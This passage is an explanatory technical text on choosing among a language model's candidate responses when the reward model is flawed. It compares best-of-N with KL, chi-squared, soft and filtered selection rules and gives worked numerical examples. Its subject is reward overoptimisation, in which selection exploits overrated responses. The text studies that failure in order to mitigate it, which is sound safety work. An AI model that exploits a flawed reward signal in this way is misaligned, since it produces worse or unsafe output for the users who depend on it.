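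The KL rule's win rate never exceeded 50%, and in one test it was only 13.9%. In all 15 cases the best penalty weight was the smallest one tested, 0.0001, which suggests that dropping the penalty would have been better. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so long responses have low probabilities and the KL penalty mostly favours short ones.

Ichihara and colleagues also tested versions that draw a response at random from an optimised distribution. These versions have a guarantee against the worst error within a specified set. They found that the KL version won at most 28% of comparisons with best-of-N on the AlpacaFarm prompts, and suggest that the actual errors may have been larger than the theory allows.

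### Why the chi-squared divergence is a stricter limit

Limiting the KL divergence does little to constrain best-of-N, because the divergence grows slowly with N and reaches only 8.0 at N = 8,192. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) finds that best-of-N is already close to the best possible trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, when wins are judged by the reward being maximised, so a KL limit leaves little room to improve that trade-off.

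Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use the chi-squared divergence instead. It depends on

C = average of (π(y)/π₀(y))² over responses y drawn from π₀,

where π(y) is the probability that the selection rule returns y. Without selection, C is 1. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the language model's ordinary responses. The average size of the error on the selected responses is then at most ε√C, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For best-of-N without ties, C = N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2. The average error on selected responses can thus be up to 8 times ε for N = 128 and 64 times for N = 8,192 (own calculation).

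The chi-squared rule maximises the average estimated reward minus (h/2)(C − 1), where h sets the strength of the limit. The solution gives each response y the probability

π(y) = π₀(y) × max(0, (estimated reward − c)/h),

with the cut-off c chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The rule never returns a response that scores below c, and above c the probability rises in a straight line with the score.

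To apply it, a system generates N candidates and finds the c for which their average weight is 1. It then goes through the candidates in turn and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. It returns the first candidate it accepts.

Huang and colleagues compare the rule with any ideal policy whose own value of C is C*. For large enough N, the loss is at most of the order of

ε√C* + hC* + ε²/h.

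The second term is the loss from setting the limit too strictly, and the third is the loss from setting it too loosely. The best h is ε/√C*, which gives a loss of order ε√C*. They prove that no rule can do better in the worst case, apart from a constant factor. Best-of-N can guarantee only a loss proportional to ε^(2/3), even with the best N. With ε = 0.001 and ignoring constants, that is a loss of 0.01 instead of 0.001.

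The limit on the loss doesn't depend on N, so generating more candidates can't lower the result below a fixed level. Accuracy can still fall towards that level, according to a footnote in the paper. Choosing the best value of h requires ε and C*, which a developer doesn't normally know.

The earlier example, in which a flawed reward model greatly overrated 1% of responses, shows how the floor works. Best-of-N's average true reward peaked at about 1.2 and then fell to −2.00. With h = 0.3, which suits this example, the chi-squared rule returns one of these overrated responses about 16% of the time at large N, and its average true reward approaches 0.91 (own calculation). The rule avoids the collapse but stays below the 1.2 that best-of-N reaches with a well-chosen N.

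Huang and colleagues' experiments show a similar pattern. They selected from 8,192 answers by the language model Phi-3-Mini, using four reward models on three sets of problems. With OASST, the weakest reward model, best-of-N reduced accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6% compared with a single response, whereas the chi-squared rule raised it by 0.9%. The chi-squared rule did better than best-of-N in 8 of the 12 combinations of reward model and problem set, but many of the differences were not statistically significant, and the comparison favoured the chi-squared rule by using the best h for each combination.

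They suspect that tests with only right and wrong answers favour best-of-N, which is nearly optimal on such tests if N is well chosen. Yu and colleagues criticise the rule as too conservative because it limits every departure from ordinary output, even where the reward model is unlikely to be wrong.

### Softer selection and the choice of N

Soft best-of-N draws one of the N candidates with probability proportional to exp(estimated reward/t). A temperature t near zero gives ordinary best-of-N, and a very high temperature gives a random candidate. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, as N grows, the output distribution approaches the language model's distribution reweighted by exp(reward/t), which is also the target distribution of training with a KL penalty. The KL divergence between the output distribution and this target shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

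This rule's exponential weighting makes it vulnerable to very high scores. In the example with rare flaws, even with the best temperature of about 2, the average true reward approaches only 0.26 as N grows, compared with 0.91 for the chi-squared rule (own calculation). Both rules give a flawed response more weight than an ordinary one, but the chi-squared weight grows only linearly with the score.

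Khattar and colleagues tested soft selection on robots that use an inaccurate simulator to choose among 75 short action sequences. They tested four temperatures, and the table gives results for the one they highlight: the share of 600 attempts that succeeded safely and the share that violated a safety constraint.

| Error in the simulator | Safe success, highest score | Safe success, soft | Violations, highest score | Violations, soft |
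|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Noisy object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

The two larger gains in safe success are each about 1.5 standard errors if the attempts are independent, and picking the best of four temperatures somewhat overstates them (own calculation). No single temperature was best for every error and both measures.

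Khattar and colleagues measured a safe success rate of 49.8% when selecting the highest score from a perfect simulator. Soft selection had a higher rate with either kind of faulty arm, so part of its gain may be due to chance or to a weakness in the scoring rule, which covers only the next five control steps (own inference).

They also adjusted the weights that the score gives to safety and to progress on the task, using saved situations whose true results they knew. In the group of tasks where best-of-N had fallen from 82% to 70% safe success, soft selection at N = 75 reached 86% with the new weights and 68% with the old ones. Across all 57 tasks with the same kind of error that were held back for testing, the new weights raised safe success only from 52.3% to 53.9%. When the simulated arm responded too weakly, the new weights lowered safe success and increased violations.

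A developer can also generate fewer candidates. Khalaf and colleagues (2025) proposed drawing the number of candidates from a Poisson distribution, which approximates a KL limit with little computation. Yu and colleagues judge that this improves little on ordinary best-of-N.

A well-chosen N is a stronger baseline than the largest N. On GSM8K, caution's advantage is 9.6 percentage points at N = 512, but only 3.3 points when each rule uses its best N (82.6% versus 79.3% accuracy). On MATH-500, the advantage shrinks from 1.6 points to 0.8, which is within the margin of error. However, the best N may vary from prompt to prompt, which makes it difficult to choose.

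### Unsafe responses that pass a filter

Limiting selection reduces the harm from a flawed response without identifying it. Wachi and colleagues show what this means for systems that select by reward after a safety filter. Let κ be the share of unsafe responses among those that pass the filter, and measure C relative to the responses that pass. For any selection rule, the probability of returning an unsafe response is at most

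κ + √((C − 1)κ(1 − κ)).

With κ = 1% and C = 5, this is 21% for every N (own calculation), whereas the probability can approach 100% for best-of-N. A chi-squared limit keeps C below a fixed value if the developer also caps the scores.

With C = 1, there is no selection by reward, and the probability is exactly κ. Only a better filter can reduce κ. Best-of-N can also be safer than a limited rule. If the reward model scores unsafe responses below safe ones, taking the highest score avoids unsafe responses whenever a safe candidate is available, but a softer rule may still return one.

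### The rules on five candidates

Suppose a language model generates five responses to a prompt, and the reward model greatly overrates response A, which is long and unusual.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Estimated reward | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Caution's prediction error | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Average distance from the candidates | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
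| Length in tokens | 300 | 200 | 120 | 100 | 80 |
| Log probability | −300 | −180 | −90 | −70 | −50 |

The next table shows what each rule returns and what it needs besides the estimated rewards (own calculation).

| Rule | Response returned | Average true reward | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | A | −2.0 | Nothing |
| Caution, λ = 1 | B | 1.5 | The reward model's internal features, typical responses and a second network |
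| Wasserstein, w = 5 | B | 1.5 | A model that turns texts into vectors |
| KL, w = 0.01 | C | 1.0 | The language model's probabilities |
| Length, w = 20 | A | −2.0 | Token counts |
| Chi-squared, h = 1 | A 51%, B 31%, C 15%, D 3% | −0.39 | Nothing, but works best with many candidates |
| Soft best-of-N, t = 1 | A 59%, B 22%, C 10%, D 5%, E 4% | −0.73 | Nothing |
| Random choice | 20% each | 0.20 | No reward model |

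Caution and the Wasserstein rule do best here because A's flaw makes it unusual. If A made a false claim in the language model's usual style, its prediction error and its distance from the other candidates would be small, and both rules would return A. Stronger penalties can also lead to a worse choice even when they avoid A. With λ = 4, caution returns C, and the penalty alone returns D.

The chi-squared rule and soft best-of-N use only the scores, so they cannot distinguish A from a response whose score of 3.0 is accurate. They reduce the loss from choosing A but do worse than a random choice in this example. Pessimistic best-of-N would avoid A only if A also had a large standard error. It is the only one of these methods that needs the raters' comparisons during selection.

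Every rule in the table except random choice requires the developer to set a number, whether N, a penalty weight or a temperature. The right value depends on how wrong the reward model is, which the developer cannot tell from the model's own scores. The developer therefore needs a calibration set of prompts similar to those the system will be used on, with trusted judgements of the responses. The same set can be used to choose N for ordinary best-of-N, so a more complicated rule is worth using only if it beats best-of-N with a well-chosen N on prompts outside that set.
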